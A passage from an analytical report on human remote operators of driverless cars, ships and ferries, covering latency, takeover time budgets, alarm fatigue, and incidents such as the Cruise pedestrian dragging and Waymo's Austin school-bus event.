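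Some participants reported things that were not in the film. One described a second roundabout, and another said that a car had flashed its lights. A third said he had indicated before going round a vehicle, which the clip could not have shown. The researchers attributed this last remark to a schema. Drivers ought to indicate, so he assumed that he had. A remote operator who fills a gap in the same way might report an assumption as something seen, and nobody else in the control room would be able to tell.

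People driving real vehicles misremember things too, and the experiment did not include any for comparison. Its ten participants also watched a small picture at home and could not steer, brake or turn the camera. Much of the current research on remote operators relies on simulation rather than real vehicles, according to UKRI's *Situation awareness during the live operation of remote vehicles*, which describes a British project meant to change that.

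### Latency

Latency is the delay between an event at the vehicle and its appearance on the operator's screen, or between a command and its effect. The vehicle keeps moving in the meantime, and the distance is easy to work out:

distance = speed × delay

In a delay of 250 milliseconds, a car travels 1.1 metres at 10 mph and 3.9 metres at 35 mph. The table gives the distances for other combinations of speed and delay.

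| Delay | At 2 mph | At 10 mph | At 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0.1 m | 0.4 m | 1.6 m |
| 250 ms | 0.2 m | 1.1 m | 3.9 m |
| 500 ms | 0.4 m | 2.2 m | 7.8 m |
| 750 ms | 0.7 m | 3.4 m | 11.7 m |

In an emergency stop, the video delay and the command delay add up. Suppose the video takes 150 milliseconds to reach the operator and the brake command takes 100 milliseconds to get back. At 35 mph, the car stops 3.9 metres later than it would with an equally quick driver aboard. That could be enough to hit a pedestrian, but it is much less than the 15.6 metres the car covers during a one-second reaction time.

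Steering is more sensitive to delay because a driver corrects it continually. A remote driver turns the wheel, sees nothing happen and turns it further. When both movements take effect, the car swings too far and the driver has to steer back. The car can weave like this even when the driver knows exactly where it should go.

*A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) measured the effect on a test vehicle. On a banked road, with a 500-millisecond delay and no software assistance, the inner wheel ended up 15 centimetres over the edge of the lane, even though the vehicle was moving at only 1.2 metres per second, about walking pace. The 15-centimetre figure is an average of just three runs, in a paper written to show that an assistance system does better, but it shows that steering can be poor even at low speed.

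The vehicle adds delay as well as the network. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), the car usually responded quickly to steering commands, but the delay reached 750 milliseconds. The paper attributes steering response largely to the vehicle's own control system, which a faster phone network would not fix. It considers the car safe to drive remotely below 20 km/h (about 12 mph). But at 20 km/h, a car travels 4.2 metres in 750 milliseconds, roughly its own length, so safety depends on there being nothing to avoid within that distance.

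Operators can adapt to a constant delay. In the 1960s, William Ferrell at MIT found that people controlling a mechanical arm over a delayed link made a small movement, waited to see the result, then moved again. This would also work for nudging a car out of a driveway, but not in moving traffic, where the remote driver has to learn to steer and brake early instead. A person can get used to a steady delay of 250 milliseconds, which at 35 mph means that every turn of the wheel takes effect 3.9 metres further on.

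A variable delay is harder to learn. If it varies between 100 and 400 milliseconds, the same turn takes effect anywhere from 1.6 to 6.3 metres down the road, even though the average delay may still be 250 milliseconds. Mobile connections fluctuate like this as a car moves around a city. Vay's control stations show drivers the current latency, and the system starts bringing the car to a minimal risk condition if the delay passes a set limit.

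Most of the recent experiments examine the length of a delay more than its variation. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), for example, people practised driving a mobile robot with no delay and then drove it at six fixed delays, from 0 to 500 milliseconds, while researchers recorded their brain activity. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) studied camera-based lane keeping in a simulator. As its title indicates, performance did not worsen in proportion to the delay, so engineers can't assume that doubling the delay will double the loss of performance.

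One experiment shows how hard these effects are to separate. In *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (2025), a paralysed participant drove using signals from a brain-computer interface. The average lag was 200 milliseconds in a simulated town, 750 on a real obstacle course and 1,333 at a test site called Mcity, and the participant's scores were lower where the lag was longer. But the lag at Mcity also varied the most, with a standard deviation of 530 milliseconds against 70 on the obstacle course. The tasks differed too, and there was only one driver. The low score at Mcity could be due to the length of the lag, its variability, the route or all of these.

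Latency matters much less in remote assistance than in remote driving. If a car has stopped to wait for advice, a half-second delay makes little difference unless the scene is changing quickly. But an operator who approves a path from an outdated image may miss someone who has since stepped into it, and then the car's own sensors have to detect that person.

### Crashes with a remote driver in control

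The same arithmetic helps interpret Tesla's crash reports. In the Houston crash of May 2026, the car hit a tree stump at 2 mph, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. Even with a 500-millisecond delay, it would have travelled less than half a metre before the operator saw what was happening, so latency seems unlikely to be the main cause. The operator had steered the car onto a grassy slope and may not have made out the stump on the screen. A driver in the seat might also have missed it, but could have felt the car tilt or got out to look before leaving the road.

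The two earlier crashes happened at 8 and 9 mph. At those speeds, a car travels about a metre during a delay of 250 milliseconds, which is enough to matter next to a kerb or a barricade. But both cars also had a safety monitor behind the wheel, with all the cues that the remote operator lacked, and the cars still crashed. Without the video and the measured delay from those moments, outsiders cannot tell whether the operators saw the obstacle late, misjudged the distance or steered badly.

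Walford also notes that the Houston report was the first in which Tesla entered a remote driver in the form's field for the driver or operator. A search of the federal crash data by that field alone would presumably miss the other two reports.

Older figures for drones look much worse. Hoem and colleagues cite research from 2013 that put large American drones at 50 to 100 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, compared with about one for aircraft with a pilot aboard. The researchers blamed poor attention to human factors above all, including badly designed ground control stations. These figures are too old to represent the accident rate of remote operation today. Early drones also broke down far more often than crewed aircraft. A 2017 estimate put them at about 1,000 hours between failures, with faults mostly in the power, navigation and ground control systems. Because the mishap rate includes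 accidents caused by equipment failure, it doesn't show how much pilots were hampered by not being in the cockpit.

### Local knowledge and a person on the spot

Drivers who know an area expect children outside a particular school at three o'clock and know which junction has a confusing filter lane. This helps them decide where to slow down and what to watch. Remote drivers also need to know where the mobile signal is weak. Vay teaches its drivers the local streets for these reasons, and Hans and Adamy cite interview research with remote drivers that describes such knowledge as essential.

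The Las Vegas results do not show how much knowing the local streets helps remote drivers. The trainees were learning the control station and the streets at the same time, so either could explain why they improved. An experiment could separate the two by assigning experienced remote drivers to a city they had never seen. The answer would matter for Waymo, whose operators in the Philippines learn American road rules but are unlikely to know the streets.

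Some problems need a person on the spot. Singapore opened its first driverless metro line in 2003, with staff watching the trains from a control centre. Hoem and colleagues describe how, in 2018, staff went back aboard most of the country's driverless trains to make the service more reliable, because some trains had developed technical faults. When a driverless train broke down, a driver first had to travel to it, while passengers waited and other trains queued behind. A driver already aboard can look at the fault at once and, if need be, use the train to push a disabled one out of the way.

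Safety concerns did not prompt this retreat. Hoem and colleagues found no reports of serious accidents on driverless metros anywhere, although they caution that nobody has compiled proper comparative data. Singapore's control room staff may have understood the faults well, but they could not fix them from there.

St. Olav's Hospital in Trondheim has 21 automated carts that carry goods at walking pace or less. Each makes about 15 emergency stops a year that require a replacement part. An operator in the control room can intervene remotely or go to the cart, which is practical because the carts never go far. An uncrewed ship in mid-ocean could be days from the nearest engineer, so its designers have to provide spare equipment for faults that a crew would repair.

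### What a control room can add

A remote operator can arguably see more than a driver. A car's cameras cover every direction at once, its laser scanners measure distances that a driver can only estimate, and its radar works in the dark. Some systems also let the operator replay the moments before the car stopped. The control room is quiet, with colleagues nearby and no other drivers hooting at the operator.

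Bodily sensation can also mislead people. Pilots flying in cloud may feel level when the aircraft is banking, so instructors teach them to trust their instruments. The Watchkeeper crew had an accurate instrument in front of them but were misled by a vivid picture. In a warehouse study with remotely operated forklifts, Mutzenich found that being able to choose among video feeds was one of the strengths of remote operation.

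But an operator has to notice the extra information and fit it together in time, and the rear-view experiment suggests that adding a picture can make this harder. The calm of the room might also dull operators' sense of risk. Some have said that the work can feel like a game, though this evidence comes from remarks rather than measurements.

The case for the control room is strongest when a stopped vehicle needs advice. The operator then has time to use other cameras and ask a colleague, and has little need to feel the brakes. The case is weakest when the operator is driving in traffic and has to judge speed, grip and distance from moment to moment. Operating a ship on a calm sea is more like advising the stopped vehicle, but in heavy weather the operator needs to know how the hull is responding to the waves, which crews used to judge from on deck.

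## The time needed to step back in

Remote operators can watch a vehicle for hours without having to do anything, and then have to act within minutes or seconds. By then they may be out of the loop, meaning they no longer follow what the automation is doing and so cannot readily take over. Better cameras would not solve this, because a sharper picture does not help someone who has stopped paying attention.

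### Why supervisors drift out of the loop

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols missed submarines. He asked volunteers to watch a pointer that moved around a dial in small, regular steps, and to report the rare times it jumped two steps at once. Although the task was easy, they missed more of the double jumps after the first half hour.

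Another British psychologist, Lisanne Bainbridge, used this finding in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper that is still the starting point for arguments about supervising machines. She observed that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people the tasks the designers could not automate. The operator still has to check that the automation is working and take over when it isn't, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

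Operators check poorly because hardly anyone can keep their attention on a screen where almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Designers also tend to use computers for decisions where a computer can process more information than a person, and do it faster. The operator can't follow these decisions step by step and can judge only whether the results look reasonable.

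Operators find it harder to take over when their skills have faded from lack of practice. They also have to work out the current state of the process, which someone already running it by hand would know. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Because the automation handles ordinary conditions, people take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which demands more skill than the routine work they no longer do. She concluded that the most reliable systems, where people hardly ever intervene, may need the most spending on training.

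Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants, but Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, expects people who oversee ships on long ocean crossings to lose their skills and ship sense too, because they will seldom need to intervene. Operators with years at sea start with skills that automation has not yet eroded, but Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have them.

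Remote operators in a pool like Waymo's don't have to monitor vehicles for long periods, but they start every request without having followed what the vehicle was doing. They don't get the half hour that Bainbridge's plant operators gave themselves to get a feel for the process before taking control.

Operators' trust in automation adds to the problem, though that trust is usually reasonable. Checking a system that has worked for months seems a waste of effort. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people supervising simulated aircraft systems missed far more automation failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied.

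People can get used to alarms in the same way. On the morning of 23 March 2019, the generators of the cruise ship *Viking Sky* set off 18 alarms for low lubricating oil, each of which cleared within seconds. That afternoon the ship was in a storm off the Norwegian coast with 1,373 people aboard. A low-pressure alarm sounded at 13:37, and eight minutes later the automation began shutting down generators to protect them from damage. By 13:58 the ship had no power or propulsion. Engineers needed about half an hour to restart the first generator, and the ship came within its own length of running aground.

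The engineers were on board and had 21 minutes between that alarm and the blackout, so lack of time doesn't explain the blackout. Porathe thinks they probably did not realise that the warnings could lead to a sudden shutdown. He wrote before investigators had published their final report, and an alarm log isn't evidence of how anyone interpreted the morning's alarms. But operators of uncrewed vessels told Lynch about alarms that people no longer check, so this happens in remote operation too.

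Fatigue makes all of this worse. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, cite research showing that night work raises the risk of accidents, and advise against scheduling safety-critical tasks at night or around a shift change. A remote operation centre that runs around the clock can't avoid night work altogether, but an overseas centre might help, because 2 a.m. in San Francisco is late afternoon in Manila.

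### The time budget

An intervention has a time budget. The operator has to complete five steps before it is too late for the action to work:

time to notice + connect + understand + decide + act ≤ time available

The operator first has to hear the alarm or spot the problem, then open the right vehicle's video and controls. Experts described a similar sequence in remote driving for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025): the vehicle sends a request for support, and the operator receives the notification, assesses the situation and then sends a first command. Latency adds a little time to both connecting and acting.

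The time available to the operator ends before the collision, because the vehicle needs time to turn or brake. A ship doing 12 knots will reach an obstacle two nautical miles ahead in ten minutes, but if it needs half a nautical mile to turn clear, the operator has only seven and a half. A car doing 25 mph will reach a person 50 metres ahead in about four and a half seconds, and braking uses up part of that.

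One slow step can use up all the time available for a takeover. In a study of supply-ship accidents that Johnsen and Park cite, failure to perceive something important contributed to 13 of 23 cases, and a crew cannot respond to a problem it has not noticed, however quickly it makes decisions. Designers need to know the spread of takeover times as well as the average. If operators need three minutes on average but some need ten, a system that allows three minutes will fail whenever one of the slower operators has to take over.

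### How long takeovers take

Researchers have mostly measured takeovers by drivers inside cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews this work and finds an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with wide differences between studies. Drivers respond faster when the situation is urgent and more slowly after doing another task, especially a mentally demanding one. These drivers are already in the seat with the road in front of them. They can also grab the wheel before they understand the traffic, so a short takeover time does not prove that they know what is going on.

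There is much less evidence on how long remote operators need. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) assumes that remote truck drivers take one to three minutes to set up, because experts said they need time to understand the scene before driving. The paper used these times to estimate how many drivers a fleet would need, and did not measure them. Competing requests can lengthen the wait. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), requests went unattended longest when an operator had four at once.

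*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Shyshova and colleagues suggesting that takeovers on highly automated inland vessels will last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios.

In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues used a captain resting in a cabin as a stand-in for the supervisor of an autonomous ship, because the ship runs without the captain until somebody calls. They asked 47 master mariners how long it takes them to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. The table lists the mariners' answers alongside the other figures.

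| Who takes over | Where the figure comes from | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Driver inside an automated car | Review of experiments | 2.72 seconds on average; study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds |
| Operator of an automated inland vessel | Experiment with simplified scenarios | More than 20 seconds |
| Remote truck driver | Assumption after interviews with experts | 1 to 3 minutes |
| Captain called to the bridge in an emergency | Captains' own estimates | 2.9 minutes on average; up to 10 minutes |
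| Captain called to the bridge for a routine matter | Captains' own estimates | 6.1 minutes on average; up to 30 minutes |

The captains' times come from memory and include the walk to the bridge, which an operator at a desk would not have to make. More experienced captains in the survey did not report being any quicker. In the most stressful emergency they could recall, captains said they had needed an average of 3.1 minutes and had 8.1 available.

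The captains also had a colleague to tell them what was happening. Of the 37 who described their most stressful call, 27 said the junior officer's handover had been effective. Only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms, and 11 called them ineffective. A remote operator taking control of an uncrewed ship has no junior officer to ask and at first depends entirely on what the automation reports.

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) tested what makes such takeovers harder. The 32 participants, some navigators and some gamers, each monitored one or three simulated vessels for 5 or 30 minutes and then dealt with two emergencies. In the first, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. In the second, the participant had to detect the problem. Participants had 20 or 60 seconds to act, with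 or without decision-support software.

Participants did worse with three vessels, with less time and without the software. Gamers and navigators did about equally well. Longer monitoring affected boredom but had little effect on performance. This seems to count against Bainbridge, but half an hour is roughly when Mackworth's volunteers began to do worse, and a working shift lasts many times longer. Participants in an experiment also know that something is going to happen. A better test would interrupt operators with a simulated emergency in the sixth hour of an ordinary shift.

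### Where the ten minutes come from

Johnsen and Park write that in a crisis it "can take 10 minutes to observe, understand and act correctly". A ship at 12 knots covers two nautical miles in that time, so the delay matters when designing uncrewed ships.

The ten-minute figure comes from EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems in industrial control rooms. According to the guide, an operator can handle six high-priority alarms an hour, or one every ten minutes. This is a limit on workload, not a measurement of how long operators take to respond in a crisis.

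Johnsen and Park compare it with two faster cases. In 2009, after birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549, the pilots took about two minutes to decide what to do before landing on the Hudson River. Johnsen and Park treat this as an exceptional minimum, since the pilots were very experienced and had an excellent cockpit. The other case is the radar plotting equipment on ships, which takes one to three minutes to identify a developing problem, and the officer then needs more time to interpret the result.

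So there is little evidence for exactly ten minutes. The captains' survey gives the figure some independent support, because the longest estimates for an emergency were also ten minutes, though the average was about three. Johnsen and Park conclude with a range of two to ten minutes, and say that nobody should blame operators who had less than three to ten minutes to understand a new situation. Ten minutes seems a sensible allowance for an operator who has been busy with something else, as long as it isn't treated as typical.

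### Porathe's alarm display and handover rules

Porathe asks whether an operator needs six seconds or six minutes to get back into the loop. He answers that an officer who has been following the situation from the bridge may be ready within seconds, but an operator ashore who has been dealing with another vessel will more likely need minutes. He intends his designs to shorten that time and to make the ship allow for the time the operator still needs.

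The first is a screen that appears with the alarm and shows only what the operator needs to understand it. In his example, an icon shows a vessel that is approaching on the port bow and ought to give way. An orange border marks this as a warning that needs no manual action, while a red pie chart counts down to the ship's automatic manoeuvre. The operator can also see the weather, the automation's assessment of the situation and its planned action, and can choose a different action with a click. Porathe suggests that a screen like this could have let engineers on *Viking Sky* put off the shutdown while they watched the oil pressure and temperature.

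The second idea is a set of operator readiness levels, which define how quickly an operator must be able to respond during each part of a shift. Someone guiding a ship into port might watch only that ship and have to respond within seconds, whereas someone overseeing several ships on an empty ocean could have minutes. The automation plans around the current level. If the operator may need five minutes to respond, the ship has to alert them more than five minutes before it needs help or handle the problem itself.

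Porathe insists that the automation must never hand the ship to an unprepared operator. If no operator responds or the connection is down, the ship carries out a fail-safe action. Operators can still take control, but he doubts that people who have lost their ship-handling skills could steer fully by hand. He would rather they set a heading and speed or drag waypoints on a chart. For emergencies, he proposes a joystick that overrides the automation when the operator presses a button on top.

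These proposals are sensible, but his paper presents them as concepts and does not test them on operators. Porathe acknowledges that they also share a weakness, since the screen can quickly explain the situation only if the automation's assessment of it is correct. If the assessment is wrong, the operator gets a clear and persuasive but false account of the emergency.

### Man overboard, fire and a lost connection

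The *Estelle* is a small automated ferry that carries up to 24 passengers across a canal in Stockholm, normally with one operator aboard. Researchers have used it to find out what would happen in an emergency if the operator were ashore.

In *Reframing Procedures and Teamwork for Man Overboard (MOB) Scenarios*, Bram, Costa and colleagues (2025) began with drills in which a drifting life vest stood in for a passenger in the water. A mariner working alone had to run back and forth between the bridge and the rescue gate, and the vest drifted off each time. In another drill, a remote operator steered so that a deckhand could stay at the gate. The operator struggled to find the vest on camera and the ferry's laser scanner did not detect it, so the deckhand ended up calling out its bearing and distance.

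In *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries*, Costa, Bram and colleagues (2026) then ran an exercise with no crew on board. Three researchers played passengers, one of whom was replaced by a dummy that fell overboard. Another passenger threw a lifebuoy and kept the dummy in sight while the remote operator raised the alarm and held the ferry nearby. After Stockholm firefighters recovered the dummy, a simulated fire broke out in the battery space and the operator guided the remaining passengers onto the rescue boat. Finally, the operator lost control of the ferry, which drifted towards an object until it was anchored and the firefighters towed it away.

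The operator found the control room calmer than the bridge during an ordinary safety drill, and thought this could help people think clearly. But at the busiest moments the operator had to follow the ferry, the radio, the rescue services and the passengers at once, which felt like "too many external links".

The hardest problems were getting help to the ferry and operating its equipment, and had little to do with how fast the operator could think. The firefighters estimated that a rescue boat would take about 15 minutes to arrive, or up to 45 if crews were busy elsewhere. A person in the water may not survive that long, so somebody or something on the ferry has to help at once. The operator currently can't switch on the *Estelle*'s firefighting system remotely. The firefighters could board the ferry but did not know its controls, and one said that not everybody would be comfortable "fidgeting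 with a computer screen" in an emergency, even with instructions.

Costa and colleagues' participants asked for simple, clearly marked controls on board that anyone could work by hand, including a pin or lever to release the anchor. In the last scenario of the exercise, the operator dropped the anchor remotely, but that command would not have reached the ferry during a complete loss of connection, so someone on board would have had to release the anchor by hand.

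The operator had easy conditions, with a warm day, good visibility and little traffic. The control room was on the ferry's bridge, with the windows covered. After the earlier drills, Bram and colleagues noted that an operator there could still feel the ferry move and the thrusters vibrate, so someone on shore would probably have found the job harder.

### The Cruise dragging in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise commissioned a technical analysis of the crash and an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and filed the firm's report with California's Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from the report and the technical analysis.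 The table lists the main events, timed from when the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
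| By 5 | Remote staff have connected to its live video and sound |
| 5.8 | The car detects wheel slip and begins to slow down |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, with a wheel on her leg |

Pulling over was a safety feature meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. The software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and did not detect the person underneath, although a side camera showed her legs throughout. The manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet, but it ended early because her body was making a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car's movement.

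Cruise's remote staff, who were contractors in Arizona, received a three-second clip from the car that covered only the collision. They were connected to the car itself within five seconds of the impact. They reported seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood", hearing the bumps and finding that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Koopman infers that they knew about the dragging almost immediately, while Cruise's crisis team in San Francisco worked it out only early the next morning. The remote staff's remarks show that they knew the car had hit someone and was moving again, but not necessarily that they realised she was under it. According to Fortune (2024), the investigation could not establish exactly what they saw.

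The Arizona staff could hardly have prevented the dragging. The car was stationary for a twentieth of a second before it moved off, and no human can react that fast. If the staff connected at the five-second mark, they had 3.8 seconds to understand the scene and send a stop command before the car stopped anyway. Drivers already sitting in a car need 2.72 seconds on average to take over, and the staff were starting with no prior awareness of the scene and with delayed video. A very quick operator might have shortened the dragging slightly.

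The car itself could have avoided hitting the pedestrian by braking the moment she entered its lane, according to the technical analysis Cruise had paid for. Cruise nevertheless wrote that the car "unavoidably struck" her. A human driver, with less than a second to react, would probably not have braked in time either. But according to the same analysis, an attentive driver would have known that the car had hit something and, unlike the car, would not have driven on without checking.

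Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from the remote staff before moving again. The staff would then have had as long as they needed to decide, because the car would have stayed put until somebody answered. They would probably have refused, as even a short clip of a person landing on the bonnet is a good reason to do so. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that a safety driver in the car could also have prevented the dragging.

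### What has to be handled on board

Waiting for a remote operator's permission works only once a vehicle has stopped somewhere reasonably safe. It could not have helped in the 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, when only the car's own braking was fast enough. The vehicle itself has to handle any road hazard that develops within a few seconds, however good its remote operators are.

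Ship operators have longer to step in, but their time is also limited. If a ship doing 12 knots first detects a canoe half a nautical mile away, it will reach the canoe in two and a half minutes. That is less than the captains' average for an emergency and far less than Johnsen and Park's ten minutes. The ship therefore has to begin avoiding the canoe by itself, and the operator can correct the manoeuvre if there is time. Stopping may not be safe, as when *Viking Sky*'s engines shut down near a rocky coast.

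Other emergencies leave enough time for a remote decision but need somebody or something on board to carry it out. An operator in a control room can see that a passenger has fallen into a canal and know what to do, but can't throw a lifebuoy. To run a ferry like the *Estelle* without crew, its owners have to fit equipment that can keep a person afloat until the rescue boat arrives, or rely on the other passengers to help.

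## When the vehicle asks and the operator answers

Making a stopped car wait for a remote operator's permission protects people only if the operator is right. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote operator a question about it. The operator gave the wrong answer, and the car drove past while the bus was picking up pupils.

### From doubt to decision

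Remote assistance usually begins when the software detects something it cannot classify, or finds that none of its planned moves is clearly safe. It selects a question and sends it to a remote operator with some evidence, usually live pictures from the vehicle's cameras. The operator answers, and the software decides how to use the answer. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this to phoning a friend for "additional information to contextualize its environment".

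The vehicle requests help only when its software detects uncertainty, so a car that misreads a scene with high confidence sends no request. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) points to a related limit, since a vehicle or the public sometimes needs urgent help that the software has not requested.

In Austin, the car asked about a fact, but Waymo's cars also ask people to confirm a choice, for example at traffic lights that have lost power. During a blackout in December 2025, so many cars did this at once that some replies came late, according to a Waymo post quoted by Stanford CIS. When a May Mobility vehicle proposes a manoeuvre that goes beyond its pre-approved behaviour, staff can approve it. Unlike an operator who approves a manoeuvre, one who answers a question of fact may have to guess what the vehicle will do next.

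Companies say their software checks the operator's answer before acting on it. May Mobility told Senator Edward J. Markey that its system must validate every suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it. According to Markey's office, Zoox wrote that its cars would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", even if the operator's picture was out of date. The newsletter Changing Lanes says the check compares the operator's guidance with the car's own perceptions.

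That comparison should catch some mistakes. If an operator draws a path through a parked van, the laser scanner detects the van and the car can reject the path. The comparison is much less useful when the operator is answering a question about something the software could not identify, because the car has no reliable reading of its own to compare with the answer.

### How the question directs attention

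A question gives the operator an initial frame. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" directs attention to the type of bus and its lights, but not to children on the pavement, an open door or what other drivers are doing.

The question also combines two things. One operator might answer "No" because the vehicle is some other kind of bus, and another because its signals look inactive. If the screen has no "I can't tell" option, a third might answer "No" because the lights are hard to see, and the software would receive the same answer from all three.

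The wording of a question can change what people report. In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going. Students who read that the cars had "smashed" into each other estimated about 40 mph on average, compared with about 32 mph for those who read "contacted". In a second experiment, a week after watching a film, students who had read "smashed" were more likely to remember broken glass than those who had read "hit", although the film showed none.

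A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to favour a computer's suggestion over other evidence. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people performing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed events that it failed to flag. They also followed some of its wrong recommendations, even though their other instruments correctly contradicted it. An operator who has to confirm a car's proposed manoeuvre is also given a computer's suggestion.

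Neither experiment used remote operators, and the students in the first relied on memory, while an operator can look at the picture again. For a closer test, researchers could show trained operators the same clips of buses and vary only the request. One group could get the Austin question, another an open question about what the vehicle ahead is doing, and a third a proposed manoeuvre to approve. Researchers could compare the groups' errors as well as their speed.

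A short exchange also leaves out what came before it. A driver approaching a school bus may see it slow down, turn on its warning lights and open its door. Unless the screen shows the previous few seconds, a remote operator misses all that and may not know why the car stopped.

### The school bus in Austin

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published preliminary facts about the Austin event on 3 March 2026. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus was heading west on East Oltorf Street at about 7:55 a.m. and had stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. It was daylight and clear. No divider separated the two directions of traffic, so vehicles going both ways had to stop.

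The empty Waymo car, traveling toward the bus in the left eastbound lane, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its question to remote assistance. Another vehicle passed in the eastbound lane to the car's right before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus crashed.

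Some news accounts differ from NTSB's. Shepardson's Reuters article, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), says that the passing vehicles prompted the car's question. NTSB mentions those vehicles before the question but does not say that they caused it. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) says that the car stopped behind the bus, but it was facing the bus from across the road. The difference matters for working out what the agent could see.

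### Why the agent might have said no

NTSB has not yet given a probable cause. In its preliminary account, NTSB does not say which pictures the agent saw, how long the agent looked at them or which answers the agent could choose from on the screen. The table lists some possible explanations, none of which NTSB has endorsed.

| Possible explanation | Why it is plausible | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
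| Other drivers misled the agent | A vehicle passed the bus shortly before the answer | Whether the agent's screen showed the passing traffic |
| The view was poor or too narrow | A flashing light can look dark in a single frame | The images the agent received |
| The agent misunderstood the question | It asks two things at once | An interview, and other agents' answers to the same question |
| The agent felt rushed | Waymo's operators usually respond within seconds | The response time and any speed targets |
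| The picture was out of date | Video always arrives with some delay | Time stamps from the car and the agent's screen |

An agent who saw other drivers passing the bus might reasonably have concluded that it was not loading, and then paid less attention to the stop arms. Those drivers were breaking the law, but the agent would have had to recognise the bus's signals to know that.

Latency, the last explanation in the table, looks weak. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres. The bus's stop arms were still out when the car moved off, so a picture from a fraction of a second earlier would have shown much the same scene. Markey's office asks whether latency played a part and whether the agent had an American driving licence. The licence question is aimed at Waymo's overseas staff, but this agent was in Michigan, so distance from the United States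 cannot explain the mistake.

Simple automation bias doesn't fit well either, because the agent rejected the prompt's suggestion that there was a school bus with active signals. Agents may get so many unnecessary questions about buses that they answer "No" out of habit, much as some ship operators have stopped checking alarms. To assess that, an investigator would need to know how often "No" is the correct answer to this prompt, and NTSB's preliminary account doesn't include that figure.

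### The recall and the federal inquiries

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months before the Austin event. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened its first investigation on 17 October 2025 in response to media reports. Waymo explained the fault in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the road.

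The filing describes the cars' own software making the wrong decision and does not mention remote operators. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December.

The violations continued, and on 20 November Austin's school district asked Waymo to suspend service while pupils were getting on and off buses, but Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reports that by 19 December, bus cameras had recorded at least 22 violations since the start of the school year, seven of them with children visible. Waymo told the newspaper that its performance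 had improved since the update and that it was working with the district to collect data on how school bus lights look in different conditions.

The district told CBS News that Waymo had received 20 citations by 1 December, but in its recall filing nine days later, Waymo attributed only 12 to the software fault. The other eight may have had different causes, or Waymo and the district may have counted differently.

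Unlike the cars in the recall, the car in the January event stopped, waited and sent a question to an operator. Correcting the software's rule about blocking buses would not correct an operator's wrong answer. The November update also changed other aspects of how cars behave around school buses, but Waymo did not say in its filing whether these changes made cars send more questions. Sending more questions would be a reasonable precaution, but it would also give operators more chances to make mistakes.

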